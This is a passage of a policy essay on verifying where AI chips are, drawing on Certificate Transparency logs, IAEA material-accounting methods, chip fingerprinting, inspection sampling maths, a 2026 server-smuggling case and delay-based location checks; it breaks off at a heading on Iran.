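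The dealer could also persuade the log operator to put a false timestamp on the entry. Laurie and colleagues do not require entries to be in date order, so an early timestamp late in the log does not break the rules. But with a merge delay of 24 hours, an entry stamped 10 November should be in every tree head from the evening of the 11th onwards. A reader who saved a tree head on 15 November can ask for an inclusion proof against it, and the operator cannot supply one. The reader needs to have received that tree head at the time, since the date printed on it is only the operator's claim. This check would not detect backdating by less than the merge delay.

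In a **split view**, the log operator keeps two versions of the log. It shows Malaysia the version with record 6 and shows the United States, which is trying to trace chip B, a version without it. Each government receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each version is a valid append-only log. Neither government can detect the fraud alone.

Governments can detect whether the operator has shown them different versions of the log by comparing tree heads. If the two logs are the same size, their top hashes should be identical. If one is larger, the governments can ask the operator for a consistency proof between them. The operator can never merge the two versions, so a single comparison exposes the fraud, even years later. RFC 6962 describes two conflicting signed tree heads as "cryptographic proof" of misbehaviour.

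These comparisons have been hard to make routine on the web. Under the 2013 specification, everyone checking a log was expected to compare tree heads, a practice called gossip. The specification said split views would be "promptly and publicly detectable" but left the method of comparison to a separate document. Eight years later, Laurie and colleagues still called gossip an active area of research. They conceded that showing different readers different versions of a log could defeat the audits, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

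Two governments could compare hashes of the log more easily than millions of browsers can. They could exchange a 32-byte hash by embassy cable once a week without revealing any of the records. They would need a channel that the log operator does not control, and both would have to continue the exchange when relations are bad.

### Would an honest log show where the chips are?

The case for using such a log to locate chips can be set out as an argument with three premises:

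1. The parties enter every transfer, including every move of a chip from one site to another.
2. Every entry is true.
3. Nobody can change an entry unseen.

If all three hold, the latest entry for each chip shows where it is. The log supports only the third, and only if readers save and compare tree heads.

The Malaysian operator that secretly sold 200 of its 1,000 declared chips could leave the sale out of the log and sign a new declaration of 1,000 chips, and every proof would still pass. But once somebody had counted the chips, the log would be of some use to a prosecutor, because the operator could not withdraw its false declaration.

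Certificate Transparency also needs the first two premises, but it meets them by other means. Browsers enforce the first by rejecting certificates without signed promises, so an unlogged certificate is of little use for deceiving a browser. An unlogged chip, however, works as well as a logged one. The second premise is easier to meet for certificates because the log contains the certificate itself, or a binding draft of it, while a chip log would contain only a description of a physical object. The site owner knows whether the authority had permission to issue the certificate, and has good reason to complain if it did not. In an illegal chip sale, both the buyer and the seller want to keep the sale secret.

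Even for certificates, getting everything logged has taken years of rule-making. According to DigiCert, one of the larger certificate authorities, Chrome's rules required authorities to start logging all their web certificates by 15 June 2026. DigiCert told customers that it would log everything, including test certificates, from 1 June.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A case from 2025 shows what can happen when a log works but its readers fail to check it properly. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. A criminal with one of these certificates and its secret key might have been able to impersonate the service to some users and send them to fake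 websites.

Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, where anybody could have found them. Apparently nobody reported a problem until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued, when somebody posted about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days and acted only after a message to a public mailing list on 3 September. That day Zhang (2025) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had revoked all of them by the following morning.

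Going by the dates in Cloudflare's account, Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. Fina revoked three of them within five minutes of each other on 6 November 2024, so it had presumably noticed a problem, but it issued six more in 2025.

Cloudflare missed this even though it operates logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates for their domains. It admits to three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Its filters were too crude for the number of names and certificates it has, and staff could not review all the alerts by hand. Because the alerts were noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its own domains.

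The harm seems to have been small. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the private keys, though Cloudflare could not verify this. Chrome, Firefox, and Apple and Android devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that look up internet addresses do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the log and they would still have worked for software that trusted Fina. A dealer could likewise leave a sale out of a chip log, or enter it openly among millions of others and hope that the one agency that ought to object had set its filters badly.

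### How operators run and check logs in 2026

Certificate logs have become much cheaper to run over the past two years. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed worldwide in 2013, and its old logs cost it nearly a million dollars a year in cloud computing. Aas mainly blames the databases, which held 7 to 10 terabytes each. Readers who tried to download a whole log could overload it, and when the operator limited their speed, monitors fell behind. Several important logs also exceeded their promised merge delay. Browser makers can stop trusting a log for that, which disrupts everyone who relies on it.

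The newer *static* logs publish the tree as fixed files of 256 hashes or entries each. The server does not have to calculate an answer to every request, so ordinary web storage can deliver the files cheaply. The server returns the signed promise, which includes the entry's position, only after the entry is in the tree. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* caps the merge delay for these logs at one minute. A chip log should copy this limit, because an operator would then have only a minute, rather than a day, in which they could drop or backdate an entry undetected. The first static log, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*.

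Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs on 28 February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs for production use. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed on behalf of Chrome's team to stop requiring certificates to have a promise from at least one old-style log, with mid-March 2026 as the earliest practical date.

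Browser makers act as the logs' regulators, since a promise from a log they do not recognise is worthless. *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) explains how Chrome's team judges the severity of a failure and how it expects operators to detect and handle one. A chip log would need an equivalent authority that could declare a log unfit and ensure that the decision had consequences.

Independent companies do much of the reading of certificate logs. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes a 51-terabyte database in which the monitoring firm SSLMate keeps the contents of every certificate log. A chip log with ten million one-kilobyte records would take up only 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so any government with access could keep a complete copy and run its own monitor.

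Monitors do not catch every violation. In January 2026 the operator of Tuscolo took an expired part of the log offline, and monitors raised alarms. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* records that Filippo Valsorda, who had proposed the static design, restored access to spare people the false alarms. He was puzzled that monitors had not raised alarms earlier, when the log stopped accepting entries and its tree head grew older than the merge delay allows, since that breaks the rules just as much as being offline. The lapse was harmless because the log had expired, but in a working chip log an old tree head could mean that the operator was hiding weeks of transfers.

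## What changes when the inventory is made of countable chips

The chips in a data centre can be counted one by one, so its closest nuclear equivalent is an item facility, such as a store of reactor fuel, rather than a plant that handles powder and acid. The IAEA defines an item facility as one where all the material is in item form and every item stays intact while it is there. Inspectors can therefore rely largely on counting the items, checking their identities and confirming that nobody has altered them.

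A data centre meets both conditions except during repairs, but a chip factory does not, because silicon wafers yield a varying number of working chips. A register should therefore start tracking each chip when the finished chip receives its identifier.

### A balance for one data centre

Suppose a company treats its data centre as a single material balance area. It starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships 1,200 to another site and destroys 300. The book inventory is:

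20,000 + 5,000 − 1,200 − 300 = 23,500

At the end of the year the staff count 23,480 chips, so 20 are unaccounted for.

If the company could only measure its stock to within 1%, as at a plutonium reprocessing plant, the standard error would be 235 chips, and a gap of 20 could easily be measurement error. Because the company can count its chips, the gap means that either chips are missing or somebody made a mistake. The staff may have miscounted, a delivery may have been short, or a technician may have sent chips away for repair without recording it. The company can recount the chips and check its records until it finds the reason.

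Counting also makes slow theft harder than it is in a bulk plant. A thief who takes 20 chips a month leaves the inventory 240 chips short after a year.

Inspectors should compare the identifiers as well as the totals. Suppose that 50 of the 23,500 chips on the books are absent, and 30 chips in the racks are not on the books. The totals differ by only 20, and they would match if there were 50 unlisted chips. The 30 unlisted chips may be warranty replacements that nobody recorded, in which case 30 of the absent chips went back to the manufacturer and 20 are still missing. Or they may be smuggled.

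The IAEA requires each batch to have an identifier that is unique within its area at any given time. Chips need identifiers that are unique worldwide and never reused, so that two data centres cannot both claim the same chip.

A thief who can no longer hide a loss in measurement error has to deceive inspectors about the items themselves. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing stolen items with dummies, such as fake fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. A data-centre operator could fill the empty slots with broken chips, or borrow 20 working ones from a sister site. Either trick would fool an inspector who only counts chips. To catch either one, she needs to know that each chip is the one its identifier belongs to.

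### What counts as one chip

The *die*, a small piece of silicon, does the computing. The manufacturer seals one or more dies into a *package*, usually with memory, and mounts the package on a circuit board. A server often holds eight packages. Nvidia's B200 package contains two dies, so a data centre with 23,500 B200s could report 23,500 packages, 47,000 dies or about 2,940 servers. If the owner counted dies in one report and packages in the next, it would appear to have lost half its stock.

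The package is the best unit to count. An inspector cannot examine the dies without opening it, which would probably ruin the chip. Counting servers is too coarse, because a thief could remove some of the boards and leave the server in its rack. The record should still list which server each chip is in. When a technician moves a chip to another server, the books need an entry like the IAEA's *rebatching*, which pairs a decrease in one batch with an equal increase in another and leaves the total unchanged.

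A register also needs a rule for which chips to include. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches an agreement under which states would declare the identifier, location and technical specifications of every cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make them. He leaves open exactly which types of chip would count.

### Tying the identifier to the chip

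The simplest identifier is a serial number engraved on the package. It is cheap, and a person or a camera can read it. It can catch clerical mistakes, but anyone with an engraving machine can copy it onto a dummy chip.

A secret key stored inside the chip is much harder to copy. The inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it, and she checks the signature against the public key in the register. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture. But Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this system to resist advanced attacks by somebody with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope and put it in a decoy. If each chip has its own key, a thief would have to repeat the attack for every stolen chip.

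Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by a physical fingerprint instead. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a program can measure the differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds, which shows its place in the order, and the order differs from chip to chip. A number called a *seed* determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed. The verifier records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, and later asks for the fingerprint for a seed it has not used before, so that the operator cannot simply replay an old answer.

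Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. Eight of the ten runs served as the registered record, and the other two tested whether the program could identify the chip. It was right 98.8% of the time from a single run. Using the better match from a pair of runs, it was right every time, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%.

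These results are promising, but a 1.2% error rate would produce about 280 wrong matches among 23,500 chips, far more than the 20 that are missing. Fingerprinting would thus reintroduce the measurement error that counting chips had eliminated. Repeated runs should remove many of the mistakes, although a larger register also contains more chips with similar fingerprints. Checking that a slot holds the expected chip is easier than identifying a chip among thousands. But an inspector also has to recognise a chip that is not on the register, and the accuracy test did not cover this because it used only registered chips.

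Checking a chip once a week for five years requires 260 unused seeds. With eight runs per seed, at the 2.9 seconds each run took in the test, the manufacturer would need about 100 minutes to register each chip before selling it. Chips already in use would have to be registered at their first inspection, by which time somebody could have swapped them.

Nobody yet knows how well the fingerprints last. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether transport, temperature and restarts change them. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which works with a different kind of chip, notes that temperature, voltage and ageing can alter parts of a fingerprint. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the fingerprints of two Nvidia Blackwell chips barely changed under heavy load, but the chips were different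 products, so the experiment could not show whether the method distinguishes two chips of the same model. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports a method that told two L40s apart every time by their patterns of memory delays, but two chips are a very small sample.

Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one based on tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic. It could expose a cheap graphics card being passed off as an H200, but it could not distinguish one H200 from another.

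Fingerprints should supplement keys for now. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated component that stores keys, though cheaper and easier to use on a large scale. Tee and Happel worry about an attacker who physically has the chip, as a dishonest data-centre operator would. If a register used both methods, the operator would have to extract the key and imitate the fingerprint.

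### Repairs, replacements and scrap

A chip that leaves for repair should appear in the books as a shipment, and the repairer should record receiving it. If the manufacturer sends back a different chip, the operator has to record one chip going out and another coming in, even though the total is unchanged. An identifier on the circuit board could be misleading here, because a repairer might replace the chip package and return the same board.

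Scrapping creates the best opportunity for fraud. Suppose the operator in the example records 300 chips as destroyed, but shreds 100 and sells 200. The book inventory is still 23,500, so the year-end count will not reveal the sale. The IAEA's agreements let material leave safeguards as waste only when the agency determines that nobody can practicably recover it or use it for relevant nuclear activities. A chip register could likewise keep a chip on the books until an independent party confirms its destruction.

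Baker suggests that inspectors could watch the destruction, with cameras as a further check. Alternatively, owners could be required to store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete. The IAEA has a similar category called *retained waste*, for material that seems unrecoverable for the time being. The material leaves the area's inventory but stays in storage under safeguards. Storing chips takes up space, and it works only if they are worthless by the end of the storage period.

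### How many missing chips would matter

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg because that is roughly enough for a bomb. A chip register might want an equivalent number, but chips differ too much for a simple count to be meaningful. The American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses a measure of capacity instead. As Morrison Foerster explains, its threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of *total processing performance*. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's published specifications imply the following:

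| Chip | Performance units per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| H100 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |

The 20 missing chips would amount to 6% of the threshold if they were B200s, but only 0.4% if they were H20s. Counting performance is fairer than counting chips, but still imperfect. The H20's score is only 15% of the H100's, but it moves data to and from its memory faster, which is valuable for running a trained model.

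A threshold also goes out of date. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a stock of chips that could supply 10% of a leading training run today could supply only 2.5% of one next year. The threshold should therefore rise if the aim is to stop a rival from catching up with the leaders. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability. Baker similarly thinks that limits on training runs should keep covering high-risk development even if it comes to need less computing power.

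There may be no particular number of chips at which an owner goes from harmless to dangerous. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually with performance. If so, any threshold for chips is a political choice.

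A chip register needs such a threshold less than the IAEA does. A bulk plant needs one to determine what size of loss its measurements must be able to detect. A full count of chips can detect the loss of a single one, so the owner can investigate every gap. A threshold would still help inspectors decide how many chips to check when they cannot check them all, and help governments decide when a loss warrants a diplomatic response.

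Baker's plan is meant to detect "many" hidden chips, but he does not give a number. He points out that the limit for each part of the system has to be lower than the limit for the whole. If a treaty can tolerate 1,000 missing chips, it cannot allow 1,000 to disappear from data centres, 1,000 more in transit and another 1,000 on the way to be destroyed.

### How soon somebody should notice

The IAEA bases its deadlines on conversion times, which it estimates by assuming that the state has everything else ready. For chips, the same assumption would mean that the thief already has an empty data centre with power and cooling connected. The chips might then be working within days of arrival, so an annual stocktaking would be far too slow to prevent their use.

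Detecting a theft late is still useful, because the thief's benefit depends on how long the chips run. If somebody steals 200 chips just after an annual count, the chips could provide up to 1.75 million chip-hours of computing before the next one. Monthly counts would reduce that to about 146,000. Chips also become less valuable with age, so inspectors could check the newest ones more often, much as the IAEA sets shorter detection deadlines for separated plutonium than for natural uranium.

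### Can the tools work without the institution?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. She asks how hard each would be technically, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how long it would take. She rates a public database of news, company announcements and other open sources as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill.

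A nuclear operator itemises everything present at a stocktaking in a physical inventory listing. The equivalent for AI chips is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which an AI developer or data-centre operator would list its chips, along with processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list confidentially to a central authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its present feasibility as low, because no authority has the power to demand such reports. A shorter list, of chips alone, would be enough for the balance above.

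AI Frontiers objects to the nuclear model as a whole. Besides citing the gradual value of AI, the article argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses and has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they can plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms may reduce the need for the most advanced chips. The article recommends building on existing standard-setting bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

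Krawec takes no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". She argues that critics usually reject the analogy to the IAEA as a whole, and that individual tools may still be useful. This is a good defence of her open-source database, but a much weaker one of the inventory report, which she rates low because no such organisation exists for AI.

The objections are also weaker against counting chips than against controlling them worldwide. An operator can count its chips whatever they are used for, and smuggling is a reason to want better records. The possibility of new suppliers is a more serious objection, because a register covering only American-designed chips would become less informative as other countries made more of their own.

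A national government could supply some of the missing authority by making regular inventories a condition of buying its chips. Two American rules might offer precedents, though it is unclear whether either required operators to report their chip inventories periodically. The validated end-user programme for data centres, introduced in 2024, lets approved operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have controlled exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The pending Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Secretary demand periodic on-site inventories or choose other methods instead.

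An inventory requirement would need to cover changes in stock as well as the stock itself. An inspector who has only a list of the 23,480 chips present on 31 December cannot tell whether any are missing. To calculate that there should be 23,500, the inspector also needs the previous list and a record of every chip the operator has received, shipped or destroyed since that list was made.

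## Checking that declared chips are where the records say

The data centre in the previous example has 23,500 chips in its records. Examining every one would take an inspector weeks and interrupt the work the chips are doing. She can check a random sample instead, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. A sample can't prove that every chip is present, but it can make detecting a large theft very likely.

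### One inspection, step by step

Baker describes how such inspections could work. He offers the scheme as a demonstration and not as a policy recommendation, and he mostly adapts methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. In outline, a visit would go like this:

1. The inspector arrives at short notice, on a date the operator could not predict.
2. She draws identifiers at random from the list of chips declared at the site.
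3. The operator gives her access to those chips.
4. She confirms that each chip is the one on her list and that nobody has tampered with it.
5. Meanwhile, her colleagues watch the exits of the rooms and the building, and inspect whatever leaves.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes the fourth step in more detail. The inspector first checks the serial number, which she can often read electronically as well as by eye, to confirm that the operator has not secretly resold the chip. She then looks for physical damage, because most ways of breaking a chip's security leave marks that are very hard to hide. Shavit adds that an operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building could remove the storage drives from a server and send the rest to a neutral site for examination.

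Baker would have the exits watched to stop an operator from moving undeclared chips out of a room before the inspector arrives. Watching the exits also helps with declared chips, because an operator could otherwise show the inspector the same chip in two rooms. To prevent that, the inspector's colleagues would also have to watch what comes in.

An operator might also say that the chip an inspector wants to see left yesterday. Baker suggests a minimum period between receiving a chip and shipping it on, so that a warehouse can't make this excuse every time. He compares the rule to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which an operator reports its stock in advance and keeps it in place for an agreed time so that inspectors can turn up unannounced. The rule would hardly affect data centres, which usually keep their chips for years, but it would slow down distributors. Operators would also need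 to report each shipment before it leaves, or they could make the same excuse as soon as the holding period ended.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that *d* of the *N* chips on the list are missing and the inspector checks *n* of them. Each missing chip has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of her sample. The chance that all *d* stay out is therefore roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If she is willing to accept a chance β of overlooking the theft, she can set the two equal and solve for n:

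n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The table shows the result for β = 0.05, which gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

| Chips on the list | Chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23,500 | 500 | 141 |
| 23,500 | 330 | 213 |
| 23,500 | 20 | 3,270 |
| 23,500 | 1 | 22,325 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |

The second row shows roughly how many B200 chips it takes to reach the performance threshold in the American export rule of November 2026. About 200 checks would probably expose a loss of that size. Finding a single missing chip requires checking nearly all of them.

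When many chips are missing, the number of checks needed is roughly three times the number of chips on the register, divided by the number missing. A register of a million chips therefore needs no more checks than a register of 100,000 if the same percentage is missing from each.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence the draw, or revise the list after learning which chips the inspector wants to see. It also assumes that no chips enter or leave during the inspection, and that the inspector recognises every missing chip or substitute she checks. If she recognised only half of the substitutes, she would need about twice as many checks.

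The opposite mistake, rejecting a genuine chip, is less of a problem when the inspector checks only a sample. At the 1.2% error rate that Tee and Happel measured for a single run of their fingerprinting program, 141 checks would produce one or two wrong matches. The inspector could repeat those checks on the spot.

Repeated visits help detect small thefts. If 20 chips are missing, 141 checks have an 11% chance of finding a gap. Twelve monthly visits, with a new random sample each time, would raise the chance to about 76%, provided the chips stay missing.

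Baker's own formula, intended for large violations, allows the same chip to be drawn twice. This makes almost no difference for large thefts. When 500 chips are missing, the formula gives 140 checks instead of 141. For a single missing chip, it gives about 70,400 checks, three times the number of chips.

Shavit's inspections are instead meant to catch an owner who has used its chips for a forbidden training run. He proposes that chips occasionally log a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors then need to find at least one chip that took part. His formula replaces the number of missing chips with the number of chips the run would occupy, reduced slightly to account for chips that happened to log nothing.

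He considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The run would occupy about 1,300 of these chips for 30 days. To have a 90% chance of detecting it within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, or roughly 19,000 a month. The formula above gives about 17,900 a month.

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that it would take 24,300 checks a year to catch a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but only 771 to catch one about 30 times as large. Faster chips make runs harder to catch, because a run of a given size needs fewer of them.

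Shavit also warns that several owners could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run. Thieves could also spread their thefts across sites, for example by taking ten chips from each of fifty data centres the size of the one above. An inspector who makes 141 checks at one of these sites has only a 6% chance of finding a missing chip. If inspectors make that many checks at all fifty, the chance that at least one of them finds a missing chip is again 95%. Spreading the theft therefore works only if many of the sites go uninspected.

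### Borrowed chips

Suppose that the operator has sold 500 of its 23,500 chips and the inspector draws 141 identifiers. On average, only three of them will belong to sold chips. If the operator learns which three and has an hour to act, it needs only three chips from a sister site and three copied labels, rather than 500 substitutes.

Inspectors can make it harder for an operator to substitute chips brought from elsewhere. They can reveal the identifiers one at a time and go straight to each rack, which leaves the operator little time to fetch a chip. They can also visit sister sites on the same day, so that a chip borrowed from one of them would be missing there. Shavit's option of sending servers to a neutral site gives the operator more time to prepare a substitute.

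Signatures from keys inside the chips are the best defence, because a borrowed chip gives the wrong signature even if its label matches. If the inspector checked only printed labels, an operator using decoys could wait to see which three chips were drawn and then fake those three labels. With signatures, it would have to extract the keys of all 500 chips before selling them, because it couldn't know which three the inspector would draw.

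### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The smuggling case American prosecutors brought in March 2026 involved substitutes on a much larger scale. The three defendants were linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded it, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which said the alleged conduct broke its rules, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

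The indictment summarised in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that false documents presented it as the final user. It also alleges that a logistics company repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

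When Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas set out where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. *EconoTimes' Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China (2026)*, which draws on the court records, reports that the compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025 and that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away and staying with a buyer.

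Some of the dummies were allegedly set out again for a Commerce Department inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

These are still largely allegations. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large, and no jury has heard the evidence.

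If the account is right, checking more servers would not have helped the August auditors as long as they only counted servers and read stickers. With nearly every server fake, testing whether one randomly chosen chip could produce a signature would probably have been enough to expose the dummies. The auditors would have had to unpack a server and find somewhere to plug it in. That is awkward in a warehouse, which gives a smuggler good reason to claim that the servers are in storage. The same trick could fool the on-site audits in the Chip Security Act unless the regulations require auditors to switch some chips on.

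When a large share of the goods is missing, an inspector can detect the loss with a small random sample. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes. If all 130 had been recorded at one site, an inspector who picked four at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

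### Checking from a distance

A regulator's server can run the same signature test on a chip over the internet, without a site visit. A valid signature shows that something holding that chip's secret key is switched on and connected, but not where it is.

The server also times the reply to learn how far away the chip could be. The think tank IAPS, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, considers such delay-based methods the most promising approach. They work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a Malaysian data centre after 5 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 750 km away, which rules out mainland China. The true distance is probably much shorter, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely take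 a straight path.

A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the reply cannot arrive sooner than physics allows. Forwarding the message to a chip in China and back would add a delay that would expose the deception. Extracting the chip's key is the more serious threat, because a decoy left in Malaysia could use the key to answer for the real chip.

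Timing also says nothing about who is using the chip, since a customer in China can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet.

#### Chips that do not reply

A chip cannot reply to the regulator's server if it is broken, packed in a crate, or installed in a data centre that deliberately has no connection to the outside world. Stolen chips also won't reply if the smuggler never connects them. Because a missing reply has many possible causes, most of them innocent, someone has to check in person.

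Remote checks would still save inspectors a lot of work by showing where to look. Suppose 22,500 of the 23,500 chips give valid replies and 1,000 are silent. If 20 chips are missing, they must be among the silent ones. The inspector can draw her sample from those 1,000 and needs only 140 checks, compared with 3,270 if she sampled from the whole site. She should still examine a few of the chips that reply, because the saving depends on nobody having faked a signature. Shavit makes a similar case for combining remote reports with physical inspection. Remote reports may be enough to deter most owners, but a well-equipped owner with unlimited access to its chips could defeat them, and physical inspection can find the damage afterwards.

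#### The argument over tracking

Nvidia has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, replies that the bill requires none of these. It cites a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. This is a good answer to customers who fear that Washington could turn off their chips, but not to those who object to Washington knowing where the chips are.

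China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The article also reports that software experts think location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security.

Some of the industry's resistance came from denying there was a problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputes this and describes vendors openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Court cases since then have made his claim even harder to defend.

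Nvidia's position has changed quickly. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described a feature that Nvidia had demonstrated privately and that customers could choose whether to install. Nvidia presented it as part of a service for monitoring the health and inventory of a data centre's chips, starting with its Blackwell generation. By the end of November 2026, the company was making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for firms outside the United States that rent out AI computing.

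The new requirement should help expose a rental company that sells some of its chips, because those chips would stop reporting from its site. It would help much less with a buyer like the one in the Super Micro case, which allegedly claimed to be keeping its servers in a warehouse. Such a buyer would have to explain why thousands of expensive servers had never been switched on only if someone were suspicious enough to ask.

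### What inspections would cost

Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central place. His example of 232,000 annual checks would then need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. At the same rate, ten inspectors could carry out 141 checks a year at each of 70 data centres. Nobody has tried this, and the rate would depend heavily on how thoroughly inspectors examined each chip for tampering.

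Baker makes his own rough estimates and compares them with the IAEA's workload. The agency carried out 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres in the world ranged from 100 to 1,000, and presumably far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. The IAEA's workload has since grown a little, to more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. A chip inspectorate that visited each large data centre once or twice a year would therefore have a workload comparable to the IAEA's, even if the number of data centres has grown considerably.

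He also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. He deliberately assumes a very large world stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation involving between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. By his estimate, the IAEA checks about 140,000 items in its annual inventories, as well as 25,000 seals, so even the high figure is only about four times the number of items it already checks. But if inspectors had to detect a violation of only 1,000 chips, they would need to examine nearly 5.8 million a year.

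Interruptions may matter more to operators than inspectors' salaries do. Because chips work in groups, Baker supposes that each examination puts 100 of them out of use for a day. Even in the extreme case where AI chips generate all of the world's economic output, he estimates the loss at 0.006% of that output, compared with about 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures.

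Under the same assumption, the data centre with 23,500 chips would lose 14,100 chip-days, or 0.16% of its yearly capacity, to an annual inspection with 141 checks. With 3,270 checks, the loss could reach nearly 4% if the interruptions did not overlap, and the company would certainly complain. Examining silent chips takes away less computing time because they are not doing any work, which is another reason to narrow the search with remote checks. Requesting a signature from a running chip should also cause far less disruption than removing it to look for damage, so inspectors could reserve the full examination for a small part of the sample.

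### What a declaration is worth without access: Iran since June 2025

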